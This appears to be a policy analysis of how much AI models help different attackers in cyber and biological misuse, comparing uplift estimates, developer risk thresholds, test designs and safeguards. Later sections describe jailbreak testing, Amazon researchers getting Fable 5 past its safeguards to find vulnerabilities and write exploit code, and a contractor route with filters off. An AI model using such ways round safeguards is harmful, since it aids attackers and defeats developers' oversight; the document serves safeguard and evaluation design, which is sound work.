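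The value of a successful intrusion depends on who carries it out. A state can pass the access to other teams for years of spying, or use stolen drone designs in a war. Criminals need buyers for the data or victims who will pay. An activist needs neither buyers nor paying victims to cause serious harm by publishing personal records, but would have little use for a drone's technical plans.

### Success per attempt and attempts per month

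Most uplift studies measure how much a model raises the chance that one attempt succeeds. That works for a novice who wants to do something once. A criminal or intelligence group makes many attempts, so the number of successes also depends on how many it can make:

Expected successes per month = attempts per month × chance of success per attempt

Suppose a skilled team has 400 working hours a month and each attack takes 40, so the team can make ten attempts. If a model does 80% of the work, each attack takes eight hours of the team's time, and the team can make fifty. The table compares this team with a novice who also makes five times as many attempts with the model. All the numbers are invented.

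| Attacker | Attempts per month | Chance per attempt | Expected successes per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice without the model | 1 | 1% | 0.01 |
| Novice with the model | 5 | 10% | 0.5 |
| Skilled team without the model | 10 | 20% | 2 |
| Skilled team with the model | 50 | 22% | 11 |

Testing single attempts would show that the model makes the novice ten times as likely to succeed and the team only 1.1 times as likely. But the team gains nine extra successes a month and the novice about half of one, and such a test would miss most of the team's gain. In Murray and colleagues' terms, the team's efficacy uplift is 1.1 and its volume uplift is 5, which multiply to give 5.5 times as many successes.

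The model could help the team even if it made each attack less likely to work. If its mistakes cut the chance of success from 20% to 15%, a test of single attempts would show negative uplift. But with fifty attempts a month, the team would average 7.5 successes, nearly four times as many as before.

The calculation assumes that the team has enough suitable targets and that launching more attacks does not make each one riskier, but neither assumption is certain. A Russian-speaking criminal in Anthropic's 2026 report attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, trying to get access to an unreleased version of Claude, but never reached it.

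The biology teams described earlier could not increase their output as easily, because each round of their work also took weeks or months in the laboratory. An attacker who needs no laboratory can use much more of the saved time for extra attempts.

### SaferAI's estimates for ransomware

Murray and colleagues, from the AI risk organisation SaferAI, have tried to estimate volume and efficacy together. They model nine kinds of cyberattack, and for each one they calculate:

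Expected damage per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

One of their models covers ransomware attacks on small businesses by groups of about ten experienced criminals. They assume that, without AI, ten such groups would each make 200 attacks a year. Multiplying the estimated chances of success at each stage gives an attack a 6.4% chance of succeeding overall, or 128 successful attacks a year. Each costs victims about $0.8 million, for a yearly total of $102 million.

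The team then estimated how each number would change with AI. One column of the table is for the best AI of late 2025, which could solve 55% of the tasks in one set of hacking tests and 12.5% in another. Another column is for a future AI that could solve every task in both sets. The table uses the most likely value of each estimate. Damage includes the ransom multiplied by the chance that the victim pays it.

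| Factor | Without AI | With late-2025 AI | With AI that solves every test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attacks per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |
| Damage per successful attack | $0.8 million | $0.9 million | $0.9 million |
| Total damage per year | $102 million | About $260 million | About $590 million |

Multiplying the most likely values makes the result look more certain than it is. The team's full simulation gave a range of $9 million to $1.7 billion a year for late-2025 AI.

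In this example, the chance of success increases most, by a factor of 1.7 with late-2025 AI, while attacks per group rise by less than 10%. The number of attempts per attacker was not the main source of added damage in any of the nine models. The estimators reasoned that more attacks would attract more police attention and require more infrastructure. This is evidence against the view that AI helps skilled groups mainly by letting them attack more often.

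This evidence is fairly weak, though, because the estimates come from the simulated experts mentioned earlier. Nine human experts also made estimates for the small-business ransomware case. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or attempts, were up to 70% lower.

That could reverse the result. If 215 attacks per group is 70% too low, the human estimate would be about 717, or 3.6 times the number without AI, and attempts would have increased more than the chance of success. The simulated experts were least reliable on the factors that determine how much AI increases the scale of attacks.

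The models also leave out any improvement in defences and assume that attackers have full access to the AI's abilities. With late-2025 AI, the largest estimated increase in damage came from amateurs sending fraudulent messages. Among attackers above that level, the estimated increase did not consistently rise or fall with skill.

### Whether models mainly create new attackers

Two findings support the view that models will turn novices into attackers. In the penetration-testing study, the model brought many more people up to the level of the best unaided testers. In Anthropic's data, Guru and colleagues found that the share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% to 56% between the first and second halves of their study year. More people with low or moderate skills were using models during live attacks as well as to prepare for them. The researchers acknowledge that better detection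 may explain some of the increase.

Live attacks were still a small part of what most of these people did. Of the 832 accounts, 69% used Claude to develop malware or other tools, but only 6.5% used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. In the study by Yu and colleagues, too, everyone gained a foothold on the outer systems, but getting further in was difficult. Novices may therefore be able to attack poorly protected systems well before they can do much damage to an organisation with good internal defences.

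The documented attacks better support the view that models mainly let skilled people do more. The extortionist wrote down preferred methods, the students had technical training, and the espionage groups already had targets and uses for what they stole. In each case, a few people used AI to pursue many victims. Professionals also seem to find models useful. Yu and colleagues surveyed 167 people with penetration-testing experience, and 95% had used models for that work in the past year. However, 85% would keep a person involved even if a model could do all the technical work.

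As with the biological cases, Anthropic reported only notable ones, and an operation with many victims is more likely to be notable than a beginner's single success. The cases may therefore make skilled groups look more important than they are. They also give little evidence of how much faster those groups became, because measuring that would require knowing how many organisations the same people attacked each month before they had the model.

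The two views are compatible, because a model can raise both a novice's chance of success and the number of attempts a skilled group makes. The pattern from biology only partly holds. Less capable users gain more per attempt in both fields, but experts in cyberattacks can use the time they save to launch more attacks almost immediately.

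## Which kinds of actor add most to the total threat

In cyberattacks, a model may help a novice more per attempt and a skilled team more in total. Whole groups of people can differ in the same way, because a small gain for each of many people may add up to more than a large gain for a few. For each kind of actor:

Added expected harm = number who try × rise in their chance of success × harm per success

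*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) splits the risk of catastrophic terrorism into the same three quantities. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) does the same for biological attacks, but it doesn't estimate how many people try or how much harm a successful attack would do. These estimates are often missing. Uplift trials measure only the chance of success, so the other two numbers have to come from history and judgement.

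An actor's resources affect whether they attempt misuse, how likely they are to succeed, and how much harm they could do. People are more likely to try something they can afford and have some hope of finishing. Facilities and skill determine how much of a model's advice an actor can use, and a team that can test and improve its work may do more harm if it succeeds. But few people have these advantages, which limits the number of such actors who try.

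The formula assumes that the same people would try with or without the model. A model might also attract people who would otherwise have thought the project hopeless. With N for the number who try, P for their chance of success and H for the harm, the full version is:

Added expected harm = (N with model × P with model − N without × P without) × H

SaferAI's *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* points out that some attacks may have no attackers without AI. All of the harm from those attacks would then come from new attackers.

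### The case for putting novices first

Novices far outnumber experts. On the simple assumption that one person in a million would kill on a huge scale if given the chance, there would be 300 such people among 300 million Americans, but only 0.2 among the 200,000 Americans with biology PhDs. The table combines these numbers with the uplift from the invented four-stage project.

| | Novices | Experts |
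|---|---|---|
| People | 300 million | 200,000 |
| Willing to try | 300 | 0.2 |
| Rise in chance of success | 3.5 points | 3.3 points |
| Added successes | 10.5 | 0.0066 |

Novices add about 1,600 times as many successes as experts. But if only one willing novice in a thousand gets a laboratory and keeps going, novices add 0.0105 successes, about 1.6 times as many as experts.

These inputs are invented, so neither ratio is an estimate of the real threat, but the exercise is useful for showing which unknowns matter. The two groups' uplift is almost the same here, so which group adds more to the total threat depends almost entirely on how many people are willing and how many of those can act on it.

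The one-in-a-thousand filter is also harsh because it applies only to novices, which assumes that every willing expert has a laboratory and never gives up. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, assumes that people give up at the same rate whatever their training. Of those who put in one month of effort, about 32% would continue for three months, 16% for six and 8% for a year. If so, giving up reduces both groups by the same proportion and has little effect on the comparison between them. It still has some effect because novices need the time more. The forecasters whom Righetti cites gave science graduates a 0.8% chance of making a virus after three months of effort and a 7% chance after a year.

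*Dark Speculation* (2025) summarises another argument that novices add most to the threat, drawn from the writings of Holden Karnofsky. Hardly any of the people who know how to make a biological weapon are the people who want to use one. AI could give the missing knowledge to those who want to use such a weapon, but it has no obvious way to make an expert want to kill.

### An estimate for three groups

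Righetti has made the most detailed public attempt to replace the invented numbers with estimates. The study covers individuals and groups of up to five people who try to start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people, without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. It compares the present with a future in which AI has no safeguards and passes two tests. In a trial, the AI raises the share of science graduates who can make an influenza virus within three months by ten percentage points, and it also helps such people write satisfactory plans for an attack.

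| | Biology PhDs with laboratory training | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could do the laboratory work, without AI | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Could do the laboratory work, with AI | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Of those, could also manage supplies, secrecy and release | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Try each year without AI, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
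| Try each year with AI, per million | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

(Righetti's summary tables label the fourth row as the share who would be caught or stopped, but the text makes clear that it is the share who succeed.)

Multiplying down each column gives the expected number of successful releases a year. For the PhDs without AI, this is 150,000 × 20% × 67% × 0.3 per million, or about 0.006.

| Group | Releases per 1,000 years without AI | With AI | Share of the increase |
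|---|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs | 6.0 | 12.1 | 12% |
| Science graduates | 1.6 | 34.3 | 67% |
| Everyone else | 0.5 | 10.4 | 20% |

Righetti gives each release a 20% chance of becoming an epidemic. In the full calculation, AI raises the annual chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.05%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

On these figures, the PhDs account for most of the threat without AI, but the graduates account for about two-thirds of the increase from AI. People with no science degree account for more of that increase than the PhDs, though they outnumber the PhDs by over a thousand to one.

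The result for graduates follows largely from Righetti's scenario, which assumes a ten-point gain for this group. The Active Site trial, whose participants were mostly undergraduates, is hard to reconcile with a gain of more than about seven points, though newer models may provide a larger gain than those of mid-2025.

Righetti also assumes that AI would double the number of graduates and other people who try, because success would look more likely. Without that assumption, the total increase would be only about half as large, and the graduates' share of it would be 59%. The effects of more attempts and a higher success rate multiply. In Righetti's simulations, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only the graduates' laboratory success rises to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their rate of trying rises to one per million. If both rise, the total exceeds 100,000.

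### People who lack one or two skills

Someone with partial training may gain more from a model than either a novice or an expert. For example, a laboratory technician attempting the four-stage project might be good at practical work (a 0.6 chance of success) and have a 0.8 chance each of getting supplies and of finishing the project, but only a 0.2 chance of working out a plan. The technician's overall chance of success is then 7.7%. If a model raises the chance of a good plan to 0.8, as it did for the novice, the overall chance rises to 30.7%. That gain of 23 points is about seven times the gain for the novice or the expert team, because the novice is still weak at other stages and the expert team could already plan.

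People like this are also much more common than specialists. Righetti's figure of 20 million science graduates is only a rough guide to their number. It includes engineers and mathematicians who may never have worked in a laboratory, and biology and related fields account for perhaps 30% of American science degrees. But it leaves out technicians without degrees, who would fall under "everyone else".

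The evidence on this group mostly concerns written plans. The Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) cites controlled trials in which people with modest scientific backgrounds wrote much stronger plans for acquiring a biological weapon when they had a leading model. The PhD biologists in Anthropic's virology trial, who lacked the relevant speciality, are another example, and their protocols still contained critical errors. No published trial appears to have measured whether a model can make up for one missing skill when people who are otherwise competent in a laboratory do practical work.

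### The case for putting experts first

Those who worry more about experts argue that experts benefit earlier, that trained people carried out the most serious past attacks, and that a successful attack by an expert would do more harm.

Experts plausibly benefit from a model earlier than novices do. They know what to ask and can catch more of its mistakes, so it may be useful to them years before a novice can finish anything with it. If so, waiting for novices to succeed in a trial would give a late warning. But an early gain need not be a large part of the total. On Righetti's figures, if PhDs began to benefit three years before everyone else, the other two groups would overtake them in total added risk about six months after getting the same help. Experts' earlier benefit is therefore a good reason to watch them, but a weaker reason to think they add the most harm.

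The usual example of a trained attacker is the person who mailed anthrax in the United States in 2001, killing five people. Investigators suspected Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at an American army laboratory, but the case never came to trial. If they were right, the attacker already had the knowledge, materials and facilities that most novices lack. The cult Aum Shinrikyo also had members with scientific training, but its biological attacks failed.

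However, past attackers are a biased sample. If only trained people could succeed before AI, the successful attackers would all be trained, no matter how many untrained people wanted to attack. A model that removed the need for training would make the historical record a poor guide to future attackers.

The letters are also weak evidence that experts do more harm. Anthrax does not spread from person to person, and Ivins's suspected motive was to win support for anthrax vaccine research, which does not require killing as many people as possible. Righetti cites a 1993 US government estimate that a large anthrax attack on Washington could kill between 130,000 and 3 million people. Such an attack would take about 20,000 times as much material as the letters contained, as well as difficult processing, and Righetti thinks only a group with substantial resources could manage it. The harm in this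 case depends more on facilities and staff than on one person's expertise.

For epidemics, Righetti assumes the same harm per success for all three groups. The study's reviewers disagreed in part, and thought that the chance of a release becoming an epidemic would vary with the attacker's training. Such a difference could easily change the ranking, because PhDs would add as much as graduates if a PhD's release did only 5.4 times as much harm as a graduate's. Righetti's range for deaths in an epidemic is 100,000 to 10 million, a factor of a hundred, so a fivefold difference between groups is well within the uncertainty.

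### Whether training and intent go together

In the simple calculation for novices, everyone has the same one-in-a-million chance of being willing to try. Righetti instead assumes that biology PhDs are ten times as likely to try as science graduates, and thirty times as likely as everyone else. Biology PhDs are more aware that the option exists, and people are more likely to spend months on a project they expect to finish.

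If experts in the simple calculation were ten times as likely to be willing, they would contribute 0.066 successes. With the one-in-a-thousand filter still applied to novices, the ratio would change from 1.6 to 1 in favour of novices to about 6 to 1 in favour of experts.

Expertise could also make a person less likely to attempt an attack, because experts have careers to lose and work among colleagues who might notice something odd. A person who already wants to cause an epidemic might take a degree to do it, in which case the training would be a sign of intent rather than a cause of it. Righetti's reasons are sensible, but the factor of ten is a judgement.

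### Larger groups and states

Righetti's figures leave out states and organised groups, which are few but have the most resources and could each do enormous harm. According to ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), RAND sorts possible attackers into six profiles, from a poorly resourced individual or small group to a state whose research is close to America's. RAND considered only events at least ten times as bad as the COVID-19 pandemic. It concluded that cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but that stopping a state depends mostly on deterrence by other countries.

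The American think tank CNAS (2024) considered states unlikely to launch large biological attacks in the near term because the weapons are unwieldy and imprecise. Others can also retaliate against a state's territory, leaders and population, while the threat of retaliation may not deter an individual who expects to die.

Deterrence can greatly change the total. Suppose a model raises by one percentage point the chance that a state can make a weapon that would kill 100 million people. If a state with the weapon had a one in 1,000 chance of using it in a given year, the model would add 1,000 expected deaths a year. At one in 50, it would add 20,000, more than the 12,000 that Righetti estimates for individuals and very small groups. These numbers are also invented, but they show that a state could add more than all individuals and very small groups together, even if it would almost certainly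 not use the weapon in any given year.

Deterring a government also does not deter everyone who works for it, as the suspicions about Ivins suggest, and it cannot prevent accidents such as the 1979 anthrax leak from a Soviet facility in Sverdlovsk.

RAND regards ideologically driven groups, such as terrorist organisations, as fairly easy to disrupt but hard to deter. Some have had reason to avoid causing epidemics, which could kill their own supporters. Righetti notes that al-Qaeda and ISIS directed their scientists towards chemical weapons and anthrax, which do not spread between people. Lone attackers have fewer allies to protect, so they may be more willing to kill indiscriminately.

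### How weak the evidence on intent is

Ranking these actors with confidence would require a count of the people who have the intent, the skill and the facilities at once, and nobody has published one. One database that Righetti uses lists 13 cases between 1993 and 2024 of individuals who pursued biological agents other than toxins. Education is known for only about half of these individuals, and at least half of those had studied at university. This fits the idea that training and intent go together, but the evidence comes from only three or four people.

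Public records also miss many attempts. Reports suggest about 0.3 incidents a year involving the poison ricin in the United States, but some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year have such intentions. If records of attempted epidemics are equally incomplete, the real number of attempts could be thirty times the recorded number.

Righetti's own figures differ by about as much. Righetti assumes in the model that one science graduate in 33 million tries each year, but concludes in the appendix that the rate is about one person in a billion. The difference may come partly from a comparison with plots to assassinate American presidents, whose rate is one per ten million people a year in the main text and one per 400 million in the appendix. The appendix figure appears to be right, since 32 plots among some 175 million adults over nearly eighty years is about one per 430 million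 a year.

Eleven reviewers, six specialists and five superforecasters, made their own estimates. Their medians were close to Righetti's, with the annual chance of an epidemic rising from 0.1% to 0.6%. The reviewers had read a draft containing Righetti's numbers, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Even so, some reviewers gave ranges for the same quantity that did not overlap.

An error that affects every group by the same factor would change the total but not the ranking. If all three groups were thirty times less likely to try, the added risk would be thirty times smaller, and the graduates would still account for two-thirds of it. The ranking depends on how intent differs between groups, and the database has only three or four university-educated people, too few to determine that.

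## Which actor a test or a safeguard should assume

Developers have to test and protect their models long before anyone knows how intent varies between groups. Whoever designs a test of dangerous ability must decide how much skill, time, money and access to allow, and those decisions define an actor profile even if nobody writes it down. Sending a model one harmful request and recording whether it refuses tests the model against someone who asks once and gives up. Anthropic's RNA design test allowed a million tokens, which corresponds to an actor with about $50 to spend on the model. If the designers don't state the profile, readers can easily apply the result to an actor it doesn't cover.

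### The actors in OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches High until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

The table compares some of these thresholds with Anthropic's. The April 2025 wording of the High thresholds comes from *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

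| Threshold | Assumed actor | Harmful goal |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High, biology and chemistry | A "novice", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Creating known threats |
| OpenAI High, cybersecurity | Not specified | Carrying out cyber operations on a larger scale, through automated attacks or automated discovery and use of flaws |
| OpenAI Critical, cybersecurity | Someone with the right tools and access, who need not guide each step | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems |
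| Anthropic CB-1 | A person with basic technical training | Obtaining and using known weapons |
| Anthropic CB-2 | A well-resourced team without a world-leading specialist | Developing new weapons |

OpenAI's "novice" is closer to the science graduates in Righetti's estimates than to a member of the public with half an hour. The definition sets no limit on the novice's time or money and doesn't specify whether the novice has a laboratory. Two assessors could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model if one gave novices a weekend to plan and the other gave them eight weeks in an equipped laboratory.

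OpenAI is more specific about the comparison, measuring the model's help against unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. A fixed baseline prevents the gradual creep described earlier, in which each new model is only slightly riskier than the last. But the baseline is getting harder to apply, because researchers have to keep a control group away from tools that are now widespread, as Zhang and colleagues did when they switched off AI search summaries. It also does not show how much a new model adds to the open-weight models anyone can already download.

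The cyber thresholds describe what the model can do and include little about its user. That makes some sense if a model can attack many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, because the user's technical skill then matters less than their tools, access and computing budget. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical threshold.

The requirement for safeguards during development means considering other actors. Before a release, only people inside the company, its partners, and anyone who breaks in can misuse a model, and account checks on customers don't stop them.

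Anthropic describes its actors more fully, but Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the current CB-2 wording covers only whether a model can substitute for scarce human expertise and leaves out other ways the model could help a team.

These definitions also change often. Anthropic (2026) lists four versions of its policy that took effect between February and May 2026, the last of which revised the threshold for novel weapons. Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its framework too, after the Hugging Face breach. A verdict should therefore state its date as well as the actor it assumes.

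Both companies have separate documents for their legal obligations. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies parts of the company's approach to specific regulatory requirements. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* places the cyber abilities of Mythos 5.1 in the lower risk category of the company's Frontier Compliance Framework, although they were the strongest of any model Anthropic had released. The two companies use different scales, so a "critical" label at one and a "lower" label at the other don't show that one model is safer.

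### Worst-case tests

In a worst-case test, the testers get everything an attacker might have, including a model without safeguards, fine-tuning, a large token budget and specialist help. OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous was close to this design. Let S stand for an actor's chance of success with the model. If extra resources never hurt:

S(actor with fewer resources) ≤ S(actor with more resources)

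A low success rate for the best-equipped testers therefore puts a ceiling on everyone who has less.

The richest actor's chance of success with the model is a ceiling on everyone else's, but other actors can gain more from the model than the richest actor does. In the invented four-stage project, the model raised the chance of success by 3.3 percentage points for the expert team and by 23 points for the technician who lacked only a plan. An assessor who treated the experts' gain as the maximum would underestimate the technician's by a factor of seven. The assessor can safely conclude only that the technician's gain is no more than 57.2 points, because the expert team's chance of success with the model is 57.2%.

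That bound is correct but not very useful, because it is also 57.2% for the novice in the same example, whose actual chance is 4%. A developer that treats the upper bound as a forecast may restrict a model heavily because of an actor who doesn't exist. Few people have a specialist, a laboratory, a seven-figure computing budget and the wish to cause a catastrophe, and some of those who do could manage without the model.

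The bound also holds only if the testers are at least as capable as any real attacker, because a worst-case test measures the best that a particular group of testers could do at the time. OpenAI's study left out better-resourced actors, as METR pointed out, and AISI's cyber results show how much a larger token budget can change a score.

### Bounded tests

The designers of a bounded test fix the actor's skill, hours, money, data and facilities, as Active Site did in its laboratory trial. The resulting estimate applies to a concrete kind of actor, but someone richer, more patient or better trained may do much better.

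A test result for one actor carries over to others in only one direction. If novices succeed in half an hour, people with the same skills and a free week should succeed at least as often, but if the novices fail, people with a week might still succeed. If a well-funded team fails, actors with fewer resources would probably fail too, but if the team succeeds, those actors still need to be tested separately.

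Some actors can't be ranked against each other. The radicalised microbiologist described earlier knows biology but not AI, while the five criminals know AI but not their target. If one failed, we would learn little about whether the other would fail too. A test team with both kinds of skill, and at least as much time and money as each, would give an upper bound on what either could do.

The number of participants limits what a failure can prove. If nobody succeeds in n independent attempts, the highest true success rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, at the usual 95% level, is:

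1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When every participant in a test fails, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate is 1% for 300 novices and 45% for five teams. Tests of well-funded teams are expensive and therefore usually small, so a run of failures by such teams is weaker evidence than it looks.

### A specification for each actor

The two specifications below are illustrations. Both would use a harmless substitute for the dangerous task.

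| | Novice with thirty minutes | Well-funded team |
|---|---|---|
| People | One adult with no scientific training after school | Two PhD biologists, a machine-learning engineer, an experienced user of language models and an operations manager |
| Time | 30 minutes | 12 weeks, full time |
| Money for computing | The price of a subscription | $100,000 |
| Model | The public chat window, with all safeguards on | A version that doesn't refuse, with fine-tuning allowed |
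| Data | Whatever the person finds online | Public data and specialist data that the team can buy |
| Facilities | A phone or a laptop | An equipped laboratory |
| Comparison | The same time with a search engine | The same team without AI, and with the best open-weight model |
| Number | 300 people in each group | Ten teams in each group |

A developer could run the novice test before every release, but the team test would be much more expensive. At $150 an hour, twelve weeks of work by five people costs $360,000, so ten teams with the model and ten with no AI would cost $7.2 million in pay alone, nearly four times the cost of the whole Active Site trial. The group with an open-weight model would add $3.6 million.

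| Result | What follows from the novice test | What follows from the team test |
|---|---|---|
| Little success with the model | Casual users of this product probably can't do much on this task. People with a weekend, some training or a less protected model might. | Actors with less would probably do no better with the same model. If all ten teams fail, the true success rate for such teams could still be 26%. |
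| Clear uplift | The model and its safeguards together leave even hurried beginners with real help, so the safeguards need work before release. | The model helps teams like these. Whether it helps beginners is still unknown. |

Starting with a small version of the team test makes sense because, if the team clearly fails, that result applies to the most actors. If the team succeeds, the developer can repeat the test with one resource removed at a time. Suppose the team succeeds 60% of the time with all its resources, 55% without the engineer and 10% without fine-tuning. Keeping the weights from attackers and screening customers' training data would then matter far more than any safeguards on the chat interface.

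### What each safeguard stops

Each safeguard works by making the attacker spend or reveal something, so it mostly stops people who lack that particular thing.

| Safeguard | Stops or delays | Does little against |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals and filters | People with little time or skill | Teams that can spend days looking for a way past them, and anyone content with an open-weight model |
| Account checks | People who can't show a legitimate reason for access | Staff of real institutions, and customers of resellers |
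| Monitoring | People who need help many times | People who ask once, and scientists whose work looks ordinary |
| Restricted release | Everyone without approval | Approved users, and thieves |
| Weight security | Amateurs and most criminals | The most capable states, and some insiders |
| Controls on materials | People without an institution behind them, whichever model they use | Established laboratories, and anyone planning a cyberattack |

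Refusals and monitoring complement each other. Suppose each session has an independent 2% chance of alerting the developer. Someone who needs a single session will probably escape notice, but a team that needs a hundred has an 87% chance of triggering at least one alert (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). The developer therefore relies mainly on refusals to stop the novice with thirty minutes and on monitoring to catch the patient team.

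The calculation overstates how easily a developer can detect skilled teams, though, because it assumes that their requests look as suspicious as a novice's and that the developer can connect their sessions. Monitoring also adds substantial computing overhead, which Constantin reports is about 20% for OpenAI's new monitoring.

A safeguard protects only the access routes where the developer has installed it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic left the filters off for those chats over eleven months. The filters restricted customers but not these contractors, to whom the company had given access by a separate route.

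### Claude Fable and Claude Mythos

Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same model with safeguards fitted to different actors. The public can use Fable, which is more restricted than Mythos, the version for approved organisations. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* that this arrangement continued with version 5.2 in November.

In practice, there are more than two levels of access. Anthropic's June 2026 launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, describes a planned programme for biologists that would lift the biology limits but keep the cyber ones, while the first cybersecurity partners got the reverse. An approved biologist who turned out to be dangerous would still not get help with hacking.

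When Fable's classifiers detect a request in a restricted area, a weaker model answers instead, and Anthropic tells the user. At launch this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Users find this less annoying than a refusal, but the protection depends on how much less capable the weaker model is and on what safeguards it has. The gap in capability may be shrinking. On one coding test, Gangwar reports scores of 49.1% for Fable 5.2 and 45.5% for Claude Opus 5.5, though coding scores are a poor guide to ability in biology.

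Anthropic and its partners tested the cyber safeguards against attackers with different amounts of patience. One outside partner sent Fable 5 single harmful requests, with and without one of 30 publicly known jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards), and the model complied with none of them. This test is a fair match for the novice with thirty minutes. In a bounty programme that rewarded outsiders for finding weaknesses, participants spent more than 1,000 hours testing and didn't find a universal jailbreak, one that works across most requests. The UK AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a brief first test. Anthropic thinks it probably can't prevent all such jailbreaks, and aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch them before attackers use them widely.

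Researchers at Amazon soon found a narrower weakness. They got past Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*. The US government learned of this and issued an export control directive on 12 June, three days after the model's release. Anthropic suspended access to both models and later restored it. The episode is consistent with the partner's perfect score, because a corporate research team is a very different actor from a person trying one public trick.

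### Why Fable's biology limits were so broad, and why Anthropic loosened them

Anthropic had filtered a narrow set of bioweapons questions for some time. The filters were part of its ASL-3 deployment standard, a package of protections mainly against attackers whom its *Responsible Scaling Policy* describes as having "relatively modest resources and expertise". Anthropic no longer trusted the narrow filter for Fable 5 because it had reason to worry about well-resourced actors seeking help with risky research, and its models had become better at real scientific work. Without special training, its models had beaten dedicated protein models at one step in designing the viruses that carry gene therapies.

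Changing the assumed actor changed what the filter had to cover. A novice may ask openly for something dangerous, but a skilled team can ask a series of questions that any pharmaceutical company might ask. A filter can stop that team only by stopping much of the pharmaceutical company's work too. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against. Anthropic therefore blocked almost all biology questions at launch, knowing that most of the people affected would be harmless.

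On 7 August 2026, Anthropic loosened the filter that sends biology questions from Fable 5 to a weaker model. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5 sent about 85% fewer of these questions to the weaker model after the change. Fable 5 can now help people with lab results, symptoms and schoolwork, and it can help health professionals with more clinical questions. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, as do most questions from professional research.

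The company started with a crude filter so that it could release the model for other uses without waiting weeks or months for a better one. It then rewrote the filter's rules with advice from internal and external experts, and retrained the filter to separate everyday questions from research that could be used for good or harm.

If the new filter still catches everything it should, Anthropic now considers at least 85 of every 100 questions blocked at launch safe to answer. The announcement states that the filter still generally catches harmful and dual-use research, but it gives no figure for dangerous questions that get through. The added risk is probably still small, because most of the newly permitted material is the kind a novice could find in a textbook and a well-funded team doesn't need.

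The September changes to the cyber safeguards benefit skilled people, both defenders and attackers, whereas the biology change mostly benefits people with elementary questions. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in software but not to develop exploits for them, and Anthropic expects about 60% fewer interventions per session in its coding tool. This helps defenders, who need to find flaws before they can fix them. A beginner can do little with a flaw and no exploit, but a skilled attacker may be able to write the exploit unaided.

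### Does verification favour the wrong people?

Anthropic's verification programmes apply the loosest safeguards to established organisations, which have laboratories, trained staff and money. Some of the actors most able to do serious harm also have these resources. If Bruce Ivins sent the anthrax letters, he did so while working at an army laboratory that would probably have passed verification. The scientists in Anthropic's five biology cases also worked, or appeared to work, in research institutions.

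Verification reduces the risk partly by keeping the number of users small. Righetti estimates that giving everyone a highly capable model without safeguards would add 48.7 successful releases per 1,000 years. Suppose the developer instead gives it to 50,000 biology PhDs, a third of the total, and its checks are no better than chance at excluding dangerous ones. The added risk is then a third of the PhDs' increase of 6.1, or about 2.0. Restricting access avoids about 96% of the increase, even though the people who get the model are the ones most able to misuse it.

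That is a strong reply for lone individuals. But it depends on nobody else having an equally good model, and AISI estimated that open-weight models were only months behind. It also doesn't cover states, which may need only one approved organisation.

Verification also gives the developer a record of each approved user's name and employer, and the developer can question the user or withdraw access. The people in the five cases, by contrast, used false names and resellers. In June, Anthropic began keeping all traffic for 30 days on Fable, Mythos and later models of similar ability, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests.

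The record has since become less complete. After businesses objected to the retention rule, Anthropic announced a system in September in which eligible customers store the data themselves and, by default, do any human review. Until it is ready, those customers can use Fable with no retention. Anthropic says the new system will still let it detect and respond to misuse. A company reviewing its own records might well catch a rogue employee, but a state-run institute would have no reason to report work that its government had ordered.

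When Mythos 5.1 launched, only a set of American organisations had access, and Anthropic was working with the US government to admit more in the US and abroad. Restricting access by nationality keeps out many foreign state institutes, but it also keeps out every legitimate researcher in the same countries, and it would not have kept out the US Army laboratory where Ivins worked.
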